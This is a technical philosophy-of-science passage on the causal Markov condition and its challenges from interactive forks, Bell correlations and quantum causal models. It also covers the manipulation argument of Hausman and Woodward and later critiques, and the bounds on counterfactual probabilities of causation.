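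Gebharter and Retzlaff also give an everyday example, in which a stone on a mountain top spontaneously breaks in two and the pieces fall down opposite sides. Their masses must add up to the mass of the stone, so the mass of one piece is evidence about the mass of the other, even for someone who already knows the stone's mass. A real stone may well have a crack that determines where it will break, in which case the position of the crack screens off the two masses from each other. Decay is a harder case for defenders of the Markov condition, because there is no comparable reason to expect a particle to have a hidden feature that determines how it will decay.

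Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, weakens the causal Markov condition to accommodate decay. In the weaker version, an interactive cause may leave its effects correlated when it is present but must still screen them off when it is absent. The factory satisfies this version because neither product appears when the factory is idle. Gebharter and Retzlaff object that Schurz's proposal leaves open whether the remaining correlation is a brute fact or has a further source.

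They themselves propose that the source is a non-causal dependence. In each of their examples, a law or background condition governs how parts or quantities are distributed once the common cause occurs. In one, a rich uncle's will leaves four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece, and after his death a coin toss decides whether anyone carries out the will. The uncle's death does not screen off the two inheritances from each other, because if the niece receives her six million, the nephew almost certainly receives his four. However, this example supports Hausman and Woodward at least as well, because the decision to carry out the will is an ordinary event that comes before both payments and screens them off from each other.

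Gebharter and Retzlaff represent the non-causal dependence by a dashed double-headed arrow, which follows the same rules as an arrow for a hidden common cause. With C and W joined in this way, the graph no longer implies that they are independent given A, and d-separation gives correct results again. This saves the global Markov condition for the enlarged graph, but not the product of one factor per variable. For the factory, the joint distribution is now

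P(A, C, W) = P(A) × P(C, W | A).

The last factor is the joint distribution of the two products, C and W, given A. It has three free parameters for each value of A, one more than separate tables for C and W have in total.

The enlarged graph also gives sensible predictions about interventions. If the factory is running and no pollutant appears, the process has failed and there is no chemical. But if someone fits a filter that removes all the pollutant, the chemical still appears with probability 0.8. An investigator using such a graph needs to know which pairs of variables require a dashed arrow. They cannot determine this from the correlations alone, and Gebharter and Retzlaff leave open how to distinguish a non-causal dependence from a hidden common cause.

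## Entangled particles and the failure of screening off

In 1964 John Bell proved that, for certain measurements on pairs of entangled particles, quantum mechanics predicts correlations between distant outcomes that no variable at their common source could screen off, however detailed. Experiments have since confirmed these predictions. Defenders of the Markov condition therefore cannot suggest, as they can for the factory and particle decay, that some finer variable not yet described screens off the two effects from each other.

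### The common-cause graph and its bound

A source sends one particle to a laboratory on the left and another to a laboratory on the right. Each laboratory can measure its particle in two ways. The setting x, which is 0 or 1, records the choice on the left, and y records the choice on the right. Each measurement has the outcome +1 or −1, which we call a on the left and b on the right. L stands for everything about the source and the particles that influences the outcomes. The laboratories are so far apart, and work so quickly, that not even light could travel from one to the other in time to affect the result. The natural causal graph is therefore

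x → a ← L → b ← y.

Its Markov factorisation is P(x) × P(y) × P(L) × P(a | x, L) × P(b | y, L), so

P(a, b | x, y, L) = P(a | x, L) × P(b | y, L),

and L is independent of the settings. Nobody observes L, so nobody can check directly whether it screens off the outcomes. But the factorisation also limits how strongly the outcomes can be correlated when L is unknown.

Let E(x, y) be the average of the product ab over runs with settings x and y. It is 1 if the outcomes always agree and −1 if they always differ. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) combined the four averages into one quantity:

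S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1).

To find its largest possible value, first hold L fixed. Write m₀ and m₁ for the average of a under the two left settings, and n₀ and n₁ for the average of b under the two right settings. All four lie between −1 and 1. Because a and b are independent given L, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so for this value of L

S = m₀n₀ + m₀n₁ + m₁n₀ − m₁n₁ = m₀(n₀ + n₁) + m₁(n₀ − n₁).

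This is at most |n₀ + n₁| + |n₀ − n₁|, which equals twice the larger of |n₀| and |n₁| and so cannot exceed 2. The observed S is an average of such values over L, so it cannot exceed 2 either.

The derivation uses the graph three times. The product form lets us replace the average of ab with a product of averages. The missing arrows from x to b and from y to a ensure that m₀ is the same number whatever the setting in the right laboratory, and likewise for the others. Because L is independent of the settings, all four averages weight the values of L the same way.

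We can also think of the experiment as a game. The laboratories win a run if their outcomes agree, except when both settings are 1, when they win if their outcomes differ. If all four pairs of settings are equally common, the winning rate is (S + 4)/8, so the bound of 2 means they can win at most 75 per cent of runs. They can achieve this by always reporting +1.

### The quantum value and the experiments

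Two particles are entangled when the quantum state of the pair is neither a separate state for each particle nor a random mixture of such states. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) describes the standard example. Measuring a particle's spin along any axis gives one of two results. The left laboratory measures along a vertical or a horizontal axis, and the right laboratory along one of the two diagonals between them. For a suitable entangled state, the laboratories win with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854, whichever settings they choose. Each of the first three averages is then 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2, so S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

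In 1982 Alain Aspect's group at Orsay measured S = 2.697 ± 0.015 with pairs of photons. Two main loopholes remained. A signal might pass between the two sides if the settings are fixed well in advance, and the recorded pairs may be a biased sample if the detectors miss most of the photons, since detection can depend on both L and the settings. In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft closed both loopholes in one experiment, using electron spins in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. In 245 runs they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, and they calculated a probability of 0.039 for a result at least as extreme if the bound held. In a photon experiment by Marissa Giustina and colleagues in Vienna the same year, the corresponding probability was below 10⁻³⁰.

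An analyst who checked only for independences would find nothing wrong. By d-separation, the graph implies three independences among the observed variables, and all three hold in the experiments: x is independent of y, a is independent of y given x, and b is independent of x given y. The last two mean that neither laboratory can send a message to the other by choosing its setting.

Wood and Spekkens compare this experiment with one in which both laboratories choose between the vertical and the horizontal axis. In that experiment, the outcomes always agree if the axes are the same and are uncorrelated if they differ. An ordinary common cause can explain this. For each pair, the source might fix one random outcome for the vertical axis and another for the horizontal, and give both to each particle. Apart from independences peculiar to one exact state, the two experiments have the same independences,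 so algorithms that infer causal graphs from independences alone can return the common-cause graph for both. The Markov condition rules out that graph for the original experiment only because, with L hidden, it also implies an inequality, which the data from that experiment violate.

### Why chancy mechanisms do not help

Bell's argument applies to probabilistic theories as well as to deterministic ones, in which L fixes every outcome in advance. The derivation above allowed P(a | x, L) and P(b | y, L) to be any probabilities. In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that, for two settings and two outcomes on each side, if a probabilistic model with the product form reproduces the data, then so does a deterministic model of the same form.

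The proof in this direction turns each side's probabilities into a function of a uniform random number, as with recovery in the ward. The left particle carries one number, u, and the right particle carries another, v, which can be independent of u because the product form holds. If we count u and v as part of L, the enlarged L determines what each particle would do under either setting. The enlarged L is still independent of the settings, and all the observed probabilities stay the same.

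Each pair then has four definite outcomes, one for each setting on each side, and the model gives a joint distribution for all four. Fine showed that such a distribution exists exactly when every version of the CHSH inequality holds. The versions differ in which term has the minus sign and whether the bound is 2 or −2. The inequality therefore holds however random each local mechanism is. A model that keeps the graph's missing arrows and keeps L independent of the settings can violate the inequality only if the chance outcomes on the two sides depend on each other even given L.

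The same thing happened in the factory, but there a single chance event, the firing of the process, could restore screening off. Here, a chance event at the source that coordinated the two particles would be part of L, so the bound of 2 would apply. A variable defined afterwards to record both outcomes would not help either, because it would depend on the settings. The outcomes agree in 85 per cent of runs under three pairs of settings and in 15 per cent under the fourth.

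### Keeping the condition at the cost of faithfulness

One can still satisfy the Markov condition by adding arrows to the graph. Suppose the source sends both particles a random value r, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x also influences b. The left outcome a is always r. The right outcome b equals r with probability 0.854, except when both settings are 1, when it equals −r with probability 0.854. This model has one factor for each variable, reproduces the quantum winning rate, and gives S = 2.83.

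A model with the arrow x → b also has to explain why the left laboratory cannot use that arrow to send messages. Since r is +1 exactly half the time, b is too, whatever the value of x. If r were +1 in 60 per cent of runs, then with y = 1, b would be +1 in 57 per cent of runs when x = 0 and in 43 per cent when x = 1, and the laboratories could communicate faster than light. The independence of b from x thus depends on the exact value of one parameter. Such a model is *fine-tuned*, and it violates faithfulness because the independence does not follow from the graph.

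Wood and Spekkens proved that every classical causal model of these correlations on an acyclic graph has this defect. They start from the three observed independences, which together imply that x is unconditionally independent of b, and y of a. If nothing is fine-tuned, no arrow or hidden common cause can connect x and y, x and b, or y and a. An arrow from a to b is also impossible, because whatever connects x with a would then make x correlated with b. The same argument excludes an arrow from b to a, so only a hidden common cause can connect the two outcomes. Wood and Spekkens check that every remaining graph leads to the product form, and hence to the bound that the experiments violate.

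The theorem covers three proposals that look very different:

- Influences faster than light connect one laboratory with the other. The de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which a wave guides particles with definite positions, is of this kind.
- The settings are not free, because L or another hidden variable influences them. Physicists call this superdeterminism.
- The settings influence L backwards in time.

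The usual objection to superdeterminism is that it denies experimenters a free choice of settings. Wood and Spekkens's objection doesn't depend on free will. They argue that if L influences both x and b, only fine-tuning can keep x and b independent.

According to *Operational equivalence and causal structure* (2025), Cavalcanti extended the result in 2018 by showing that every causal model of a theory requires fine-tuning if the theory violates the CHSH inequality and the choice of one measurement does not disturb the statistics of the other.

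Fine-tuning does not refute a causal model. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that the exact balance in the de Broglie–Bohm theory results from equilibration, much as a gas settles into a uniform temperature. Wood and Spekkens point out that this explains the fine-tuning but also implies that small departures from equilibrium could in principle carry signals faster than light. *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling* (2025) accepts that models with backward arrows must be fine-tuned but considers them worth exploring, perhaps mostly as a guide to better theories. However, anyone who defends the Markov condition by accepting fine-tuned models can no longer treat faithfulness as a general rule.

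The alternative is to give up the product form. Gebharter and Retzlaff's dashed arrow, which represents a non-causal dependence, would replace L and connect a and b directly. Since a is then a collider on the path from x to b, the enlarged graph implies all three observed independences without fine-tuning. A value of S above 2 also shows that the dashed arrow does not represent a hidden common cause. But the arrow does not provide a causal explanation of the dependence.

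### Quantum versions of the condition

A third response keeps the common-cause graph but replaces the probabilities in it. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, let the common cause be a quantum system L, from which two other systems, A and B, develop. The conditional probability P(A, B | L) gives way to a quantum channel, a rule that assigns a state of the outgoing systems to each state of the incoming one. We can write a channel as a matrix, ρ(AB | L). The new condition is

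ρ(AB | L) = ρ(A | L) ρ(B | L).

The order in which one multiplies matrices usually matters, but here the two factors must commute, meaning that both orders give the same product.

Allen and colleagues justify the condition by adapting the theorem about deterministic mechanisms with independent errors. They replace determinism with the assumption that all closed quantum systems evolve unitarily, that is, reversibly and without chance. They replace the error terms with extra, initially uncorrelated quantum systems, each of which can influence only one of A and B. They prove that a channel has the product form if and only if it can arise in this way.

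Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov (2019), in *Quantum Causal Models*, extend this to any directed acyclic graph. Each node is a place where someone could intervene on a quantum system, so it has both an incoming and an outgoing system. The whole process is described by

σ = the product of ρ(Ai | PA(Ai)) over all nodes Ai,

where all the factors commute. Unlike a joint distribution, σ does not assign probabilities to values that the systems have on their own. Combined with a description of what experimenters do at each node, it gives the probabilities of the results they will record. To predict the effect of a hard intervention, we delete the factor for the target node, as in the truncated factorisation. Barrett and colleagues also prove that d-separation identifies exactly the independences that the graph guarantees, for a suitable quantum notion of independence.

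The classical Markov condition is a special case of the quantum one. If all the matrices are diagonal in a fixed basis at each node, their diagonal entries are ordinary conditional probabilities. Multiplying diagonal matrices multiplies the corresponding entries, so the quantum product becomes the Markov factorisation.

In the Bell experiment, L is the pair of particles, and the channel simply sends one particle to each laboratory. This channel has the product form, even though the outcomes violate the CHSH inequality. The probabilities of the outcomes are

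P(a, b | x, y) = Tr[ρ(L) (M(a | x) ⊗ N(b | y))],

where ρ(L) is the state of the pair, M and N represent the two measurements, ⊗ combines them into one measurement on the pair, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. If the pair is in a random mixture of separate states for the two particles, the formula reduces to the classical average over L, and S cannot exceed 2. An entangled state allows no such reduction. But in either case the probabilities of b do not depend on x, whatever the state of the pair and whatever the two laboratories measure. The quantum model therefore needs no fine-tuning to rule out signals.

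Quantum graphs can also be more restrictive than classical ones. The graph with the arrows L → B, L → C and B → C is complete, so the classical factorisation holds for any distribution. In the quantum version, the channels into B and C must commute. Allen and colleagues show that the system leaving L must therefore split, possibly after a measurement, into one part that goes to B and another that goes directly to C. *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) calls this apparent extra restriction curious.

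Another difference is that a classical model can safely leave out common causes that never vary, while a quantum model sometimes cannot. Allen and colleagues give the example of an operation that turns one particle in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into two in the joint state α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. The operation needs a second particle, which always starts in the state |0⟩. The product form fails if the first particle is treated as the only common cause, because the second particle also influences both outputs and can contribute to their correlation even though its initial state never varies.

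It is debatable how much of the original condition this saves. The outcomes a and b are still correlated given the state of the source and both settings, so screening off in the ordinary sense is lost. Wood and Spekkens proposed looking for quantum causal models, but warned that someone would have to show that the formalism is a form of causal explanation and not "just a mathematical artifice". The unitary justification addresses part of this worry because it derives the product from an account of which systems influence which. But it assumes that the extra systems start out uncorrelated. Barrett and colleagues call the classical counterpart of this assumption substantial and do not try to justify it.

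Researchers have also not agreed on a single quantum condition. *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018) proposes one that places the same constraints on a common cause as on a common effect. Under this condition, a common cause does not screen off its effects. Some processes may also have no fixed graph. In the *quantum switch*, which Costa, Rubino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Indefinite Quantum Causality*, the state of one particle controls the order in which two operations act on another. If the controlling particle is in a superposition of its two states, neither operation definitely comes first, so an arrow between them would be wrong in either direction. Several laboratories report building such a switch, although physicists disagree about whether these experiments realise an indefinite order or only simulate it.

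### Why everyday systems may still obey the condition

Papineau accepts that the derivation of Reichenbach's principle from deterministic laws fails if outcomes are undetermined, because they may then "coordinate themselves", as entangled particles do. But he argues that such coordination appears only under carefully controlled conditions. Outside the laboratory, entangled particles soon run into other objects, none of which is arranged to reveal their entanglement. The results of these encounters will generally be independent, so everyday systems, which Papineau calls pseudo-deterministic, show the same pattern of correlations that deterministic systems would.

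Collisions of this kind quickly remove violations of the CHSH inequality. If stray molecules register the vertical spin of both particles before the particles reach the laboratories, S falls from 2.83 to 1.41 for the same four measurements.

A sceptic can answer that this removes the violation but not necessarily the correlation. The two vertical spins still always agree, and so do the traces they leave in the molecules. Papineau's claim is most plausible when the two particles meet objects that respond to unrelated properties, such as the vertical spin of one and the horizontal spin of the other, because the results are then independent. But ordinary matter responds to the position of nearly everything that hits it. When a particle at rest decays into two charged fragments in a cloud chamber, the fragments collide with the vapour and leave visible tracks. These tracks run in opposite directions,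 so the collisions have not made their directions independent.

Since such correlations satisfy the CHSH inequality, a hidden common cause could explain them. If there is none, the decay is an interactive fork and does not screen off one track from the other. Papineau can reply that once the tracks exist, they screen off their later effects from one another, such as two photographs of different parts of the chamber. The Markov condition would then hold for most later events but still fail for the tracks themselves.

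## The argument from manipulation

Some philosophers defend the Markov condition as part of our idea of a cause. Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other. If they are right, a cause whose effects stay correlated even after we condition on it, as in Cartwright's factory example, conflicts with what we mean by causation.

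On a hospital ward, the severity of a patient's disease affects discharge, but sending the patient home does not change how severe the disease was. Hausman and Woodward start from facts like this about what happens when someone intervenes, and try to derive which variables are independent when nobody does.

### The premises

*The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation* (Evans and Shrapnel) sets out Woodward's definition of an intervention for testing whether X causes Y. The intervention must cause X and break the link between X and its other causes. It must have no causal connection with Y except through X, and it must be statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a route that bypasses X. Tossing a coin to decide which patients go home would qualify, but sending home the patients whose families ask would not, since families may ask sooner if the illness was mild.

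The 1999 paper states modularity in terms of equations. One can set any subset of the variables to values within some range without changing the equations for the other variables. According to Suárez and San Pedro (2008), in *Causal Markov, Robustness and the Quantum Correlations*, the argument also assumes causal sufficiency, a causal explanation for every correlation, and causes outside the model that can serve as interventions.

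Cartwright's criticisms exposed "gaps and difficulties" in this argument, as Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledge. Their restatement replaces the equations with probabilities. In Evans and Shrapnel's reconstruction it has five premises:

- **Omitted causes:** each cause outside the model acts directly on exactly one variable in it, and has no causal connection with any other variable except the effects of that one.
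- **Interventions:** it is possible to intervene on X alone, setting its value or its probability distribution without regard to its other causes.
- **Modularity:** if X does not cause Y, intervening on X leaves the probability distribution of Y unchanged.
- **Determination of probabilities:** the direct causes of a variable, inside and outside the model, fix its probability distribution.
- **No spontaneous correlations:** every correlation has a causal explanation.

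### From interventions to correlations

The argument is meant to show that if X does not cause Y, then X and Y are independent given the parents of X. In the ward, X is discharge and Y is severity.

1. Hold the parents of X fixed, for example by considering only patients who recovered. If X no longer varies, it is trivially independent of Y.
2. If X still varies, its parents cannot be responsible, so a cause outside the model must be. Suppose recovered patients go home exactly when someone there can look after them.
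3. This omitted cause acts only on X and has no causal connection with Y. Since there are no spontaneous correlations, it is also statistically independent of Y. Having help at home is no more common among mild cases than among severe ones.
4. The omitted cause therefore varies X just as an intervention would. The ward might as well have held a lottery among the recovered patients.
5. Since discharge does not cause severity, modularity implies that varying discharge in this way makes no difference to severity. Severe cases make up 37 per cent of the recovered patients who go home and 37 per cent of those who stay.

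Modularity concerns interventions, whereas the Markov condition concerns a ward where nobody has intervened. We can infer the Markov condition from modularity only because the omitted cause varies discharge while recovery stays fixed.

### When the remaining variation is chance

Suppose instead that nothing determines in advance which recovered patients go home. Each has a 0.9 probability of leaving, and those who stay do not differ beforehand from those who leave. Step 2 then fails, because discharge varies even though no cause has been omitted.

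Hausman and Woodward allow for such cases by treating probabilistic causation as deterministic causation of probabilities. The causes of discharge fix its probability at 0.9, and an intervention might raise it to 0.95. By modularity, raising it would not change the share of severe cases. But the Markov condition requires that, among patients who all have a 0.9 probability of discharge, the same proportion of mild cases as of severe cases actually leave, and modularity does not guarantee this.

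Cartwright's factory satisfies modularity but violates the Markov condition. Suppose an engineer empties the chemical tank every day and decides by lottery whether to refill it. When the factory runs, the pollutant still appears with probability 0.8, whatever the result of the lottery. This is what modularity requires, because the chemical does not cause the pollutant. Adjusting the chemical process would affect both products, so it would not count as an intervention on either. The Markov condition fails because, when the factory runs without interference, each product appears only when the other does.

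The argument needs the premise that there are no spontaneous correlations to exclude the factory. For chancy mechanisms, this premise means that the chance outcomes of different mechanisms are independent given their causes. Hausman and Woodward themselves describe it as "at least close to the factorization claim".

They also suggest that modularity already contains this premise, but that depends on how one reads modularity. Suppose the engineer destroys the chemical on a random quarter of the days when it appears, which lowers its probability on running days to 0.6. The probability of the pollutant stays at 0.8, so modularity holds if it concerns only the overall distribution of the pollutant. But the pollutant is certain to be present on days when the chemical survives, and its probability is 0.5 on the other running days. If modularity also rules out this correlation, the factory violates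 it. Modularity then excludes spontaneous correlations, but only because it already includes the independence that the argument was supposed to establish.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue more modestly that violations of the Markov condition conflict with widely shared expectations about causes. People do not expect spontaneous correlations, and they expect dependence under intervention to be related in certain ways to dependence without it. The factory defies both expectations, since its two products always appear together but filtering one out does not affect the other. These expectations are good evidence of how people ordinarily think of causes, but weaker evidence that every cause must behave that way, because they come largely from systems that satisfy the condition.

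The authors also doubt Cartwright's claim that the condition typically fails when a chancy process has by-products, though this leaves room for occasional failures. In the 1999 paper, they argue that the condition does not apply to the correlations between entangled particles, so these correlations neither satisfy nor violate it. On this view, the two particles form a single system without separate mechanisms, and nobody can intervene to set the outcome of a measurement.

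Suárez and San Pedro object that the Markov condition does not mention interventions, so it can apply where they are impossible. This seems right. If nobody can intervene on the outcomes, the argument from manipulation gives no reason to expect screening off, but we can still ask whether the source screens off the outcomes from each other.

Their second reply is less convincing. They point out that experimenters can at least intervene on the probabilities. If the experimenters on the left find "spin up" and report this in time, those on the right can choose an axis along which "spin down" is certain, or one along which it is less likely. But a setting chosen this way depends on the left outcome, so it does not meet Woodward's definition of an intervention for testing whether the right outcome affects the left one.

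### Cartwright's objections

Cartwright (2002) distinguishes two theses in the original argument. She accepts the first, that an equation states a causal law if it remains true under interventions on the variables it treats as causes. This thesis provides a method for testing causal hypotheses. She rejects the second, which begins with the claim that our concept of a causal law requires each effect to be independently manipulable.

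*Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) illustrates the problem with an ordinary toaster. When the toast is ready, a lever moves, which opens the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it moves exactly as the lever does. There seems to be no separate cause that could move the rack alone.

Hausman argued that an effect's complete cause includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that different effects will not share all of these. The bolts might then be a cause specific to the rack. Cartwright replies that they are part of the design that gives the toaster its causal laws, not a cause operating within it. The bolts also need not vary in the way Hausman's argument requires, since every properly built toaster of this design has them and, if we include faulty toasters, faults in the bolts may be correlated with faults elsewhere.

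The toaster satisfies the Markov condition. The lever's position fixes the rack's position, so by step 1 the rack is independent of the circuit given the lever. But the example shows that the condition can hold even when an effect has no cause of its own. The example does not rule out interventions that replace a mechanism, such as unbolting the rack. Cartwright discusses these separately and sees no reason to assume that they are always possible either.

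Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, makes three objections to the restated argument. One is that its premise is about testing for causes, not using them. Modularity is equivalent to the claim that if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y, then X causes Y. The claim that people can use causes to manipulate their effects is the converse, that if X causes Y, then some intervention on X would change Y.

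Someone can accept that every relation that passes the test is causal but deny that every causal relation passes it. In *Modularity*, Cartwright imagines a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all the others. The movement of one part may still cause the movement of the next, even though nobody can use the first to control the second.

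This objection succeeds against the slogan that the Markov condition is implicit in manipulability, but it is weaker against Woodward's theory of causation, which includes both claims. On that theory, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change the distribution of Y while the other relevant variables stay fixed. A defender of the theory can therefore use the testing half without inferring it from the other half.

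Another objection is that causal claims can be testable without the Markov condition. *Modularity* had already argued that a test does not require an intervention that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. For instance, giving patients a pill can help them by raising their hopes as well as by delivering the drug. Suppose 45 per cent of patients recover without a pill, 55 per cent with a dummy pill and 80 per cent with the real one. If the two influences add up, the drug accounts for 25 points of the 35-point improvement in the recovery rate. The researchers need to know the size of the effect of raised hopes, but it does not have to be zero. The factory also allows a causal test, since the engineer's lottery shows that the chemical does not cause the pollutant.

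Omitted causes also give an experimenter little help because, as Cartwright remarks, nobody can use an unknown cause to test anything. The derivation does not strictly require anyone to manipulate the omitted cause, since it is enough for that cause to vary by itself. But the conclusion then depends on how discharge happens to vary naturally, not on what people can do.

Cartwright regards the attempt to connect the nature of causation with methods of causal inference as a model for philosophers, but she thinks this particular link "is just not there". Her remaining objection is that the proof is invalid.

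### Steel's comment and the repaired argument

Steel (2006) reaches the same verdict in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, and adds that even the intended conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. The five steps concern one Y at a time, but the condition requires X to be independent, given its parents, of all its non-descendants taken together.

In the earlier example of two coin tosses and a third, causally unconnected variable that indicates whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent. The weaker conclusion therefore holds, but the Markov condition fails.

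According to Steel, the argument is invalid because modularity concerns pairs of variables and its interventions are "arrow-breaking", or hard. The coins illustrate both features. If someone sets the first variable by a new toss, it becomes independent of the other two taken together, so the experiment removes the coordination it would need to detect. Similarly, the engineer's lottery cuts the chemical off from the process that coordinates it with the pollutant. The Markov condition depends on the original source of variation, which an arrow-breaking intervention replaces with a new one.

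According to Steel, a different formulation of modularity makes the argument valid, though it is doubtful that the result gives any substantially new insight into the basis of the condition. One can see why by writing out what the argument needs. Let N stand for the values of all the non-descendants of X, including its parents, whose values are pa. Let U be the omitted cause of X. By the rules of probability,

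P(X = x | N) = the sum over u of P(X = x | N, U = u) × P(U = u | N).

Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. The first is that U is independent of all the non-descendants taken together, so P(U = u | N) is just P(U = u). The second is that, once pa and u are given, the other non-descendants make no difference to X. Then

P(X = x | N) = the sum over u of P(X = x | pa, U = u) × P(U = u).

The result depends only on pa, which is the full Markov condition. If the mechanism is deterministic, pa and u fix X, so the second assumption holds automatically. The proof then needs only steps 1 and 2 and a stronger version of step 3. It uses neither modularity nor interventions, and is essentially the familiar theorem about deterministic mechanisms with independent errors.

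The first assumption is hard to justify without presupposing the conclusion. The usual reason for accepting it is again a common cause principle, here extended to sets of variables. Evans and Shrapnel point out that the Markov condition entails this principle, and conclude that the argument's premises are not clearly distinguishable from the condition. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau similarly objects that because Woodward's theory defines interventions in causal terms, it cannot fully explain how anyone can infer causes from correlations alone.

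Actual experiments can still make the first assumption true for the variable they control. Suárez and San Pedro report that Steel, in the 2005 paper on indeterminism, regards controlled experiments as one way to ensure that exogenous variables are independent. But for chancy mechanisms, the second assumption is again that the chance outcomes are independent, and randomising their common cause does not make them independent. If the owners of Cartwright's factory tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to run it, the chemical and the pollutant would still appear on exactly the same days.

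## Counterfactuals that the factorisation leaves open

A randomised trial of the ward's drug would show how many patients recover with it and how many without it, but not whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. That is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened in an actual case if something had been different. The Markov condition and modularity together let us predict the result of every intervention on the modelled variables, but they generally leave such questions open.

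Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. The ward's recovery rate with the drug is 0.58 under observation and 0.70 under intervention. An example of a counterfactual question, from De Lara, is whether Alice, who took no aspirin, would have got rid of her headache if she had taken it. Counterfactuals depend on how a patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it, and no table of conditional probabilities contains that information.

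### One trial, many deterministic models

Suppose that a trial assigns a drug at random, and that patients recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.4 if not. In a deterministic model, background factors fix how each patient would respond to either treatment, so there are four types of patient. Let b be the share whom the drug helps. The two recovery rates then determine the other shares:

| Type of patient | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated | Share |
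|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | yes | no | b |
| Harmed | no | yes | b − 0.3 |
| Recovers either way | yes | yes | 0.7 − b |
| Recovers neither way | no | no | 0.6 − b |

No share can be negative, so b lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Jin Tian and Pearl, who published bounds of this kind in 2000, call b the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, state the general version for an unconfounded treatment:

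max(0, P(R = 1 | T = 1) − P(R = 1 | T = 0)) ≤ b ≤ min(P(R = 1 | T = 1), P(R = 0 | T = 0)).

Two simple models reach the two ends of the range. In both, each patient has a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, and treated patients recover if u is at most 0.7. In the first model, untreated patients recover if u is at most 0.4, so the drug helps 30 per cent of patients and harms nobody. In the second, untreated patients recover if u is above 0.6, so the drug helps 60 per cent and harms 30 per cent. Both models have the graph T → R and independent error terms, and no trial could distinguish them.

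Two related quantities concern patients whose outcome we already know. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the drug. Here it is b/0.7, so it lies between 0.43 and 0.86. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug. It is b/0.6, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.

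The limits on b have the same form as the limits on how often Cartwright's factory yields both the chemical and the pollutant. Although the city can count the days on which both appear, nobody can count the patients who would recover with the drug but not without it.

### Beckers's semantics

For models with probabilistic mechanisms, Beckers proposes a rule that replaces the range with a single figure. The rule starts from an actual case, in which every variable has a known value, and has three steps:

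1. In each mechanism's table, find the row that matches the actual values of the parents, and give the actual outcome probability 1 in that row. Leave the other rows alone.
2. Carry out the hypothetical intervention by replacing the mechanism of its target.
3. Work through the graph from causes to effects. A variable whose parents still have their actual values keeps its own actual value. A variable with a changed parent gets a fresh draw from its original table.

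A patient on the ward with a mild case got the drug, recovered and left within the month. To find the probability that the patient would still have left without the drug, we keep severity the same and draw recovery afresh, because one of its parents has changed. Untreated mild cases recover with probability 0.7. If the patient recovers in this draw, discharge keeps its actual value because its only parent is unchanged, so the patient leaves. If not, the patient leaves with probability 0.1. The probability of leaving is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. If we drew discharge afresh in both cases, it would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

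The first step prevents an error that Beckers found in Pearl's book. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) reports that Pearl's procedure for causal Bayesian networks uses the evidence to update only the variables without parents. For our patient, severity is the only such variable. Even with no intervention, the procedure would therefore give a probability of only 0.69 that the patient left, although we know the patient did.

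In the trial, we apply the rule to each of the four possible actual cases and average the results. If half the patients get the drug, the calculation is:

| Actual case | Share of patients | Probability of recovery if treated | Probability of no recovery if untreated | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.35 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.15 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
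| Untreated, recovered | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 0.30 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.21 |

The total is 0.42, or 0.7 × 0.6, whatever share of patients the trial treats. The probability of necessity is 0.6 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.7. Both equal rates in the trial because, under this rule, a patient's outcome with one treatment is no evidence about the outcome with the other.

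### Independence across alternative settings

The figure of 0.42 depends on that last assumption. Suppose each patient has two random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. A treated patient recovers if the first is at most 0.7, and an untreated patient recovers if the second is at most 0.4. Then b is 0.3 if the two numbers are always equal, 0.6 if they always add up to 1, and 0.42 if they are independent.

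A trial reveals the effect of only one of the two numbers for each patient, so it cannot show how the two are related. Treating the same patient again next month doesn't help, because the result would be next month's outcome, not the one the patient would have had this month.

De Lara builds a general method on this separation. A *canonical representation* of a Markovian model specifies the probabilities under each setting of the parents separately from the dependence between outcomes under different settings. Experiments can typically test the probabilities, but the analyst has to choose the dependence. The analyst can then update the probabilities with new data without revising that choice.

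The choice can matter a great deal for individuals. In De Lara's dose example, Alice receives a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The average for a dose of 6 is 9.7. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, Alice would have scored 6.9 on the higher dose. If the ranks reverse, she would have scored 12.6. If the outcomes are independent, her low score can't be used to predict her score on the higher dose, and our best estimate is the average of 9.7.

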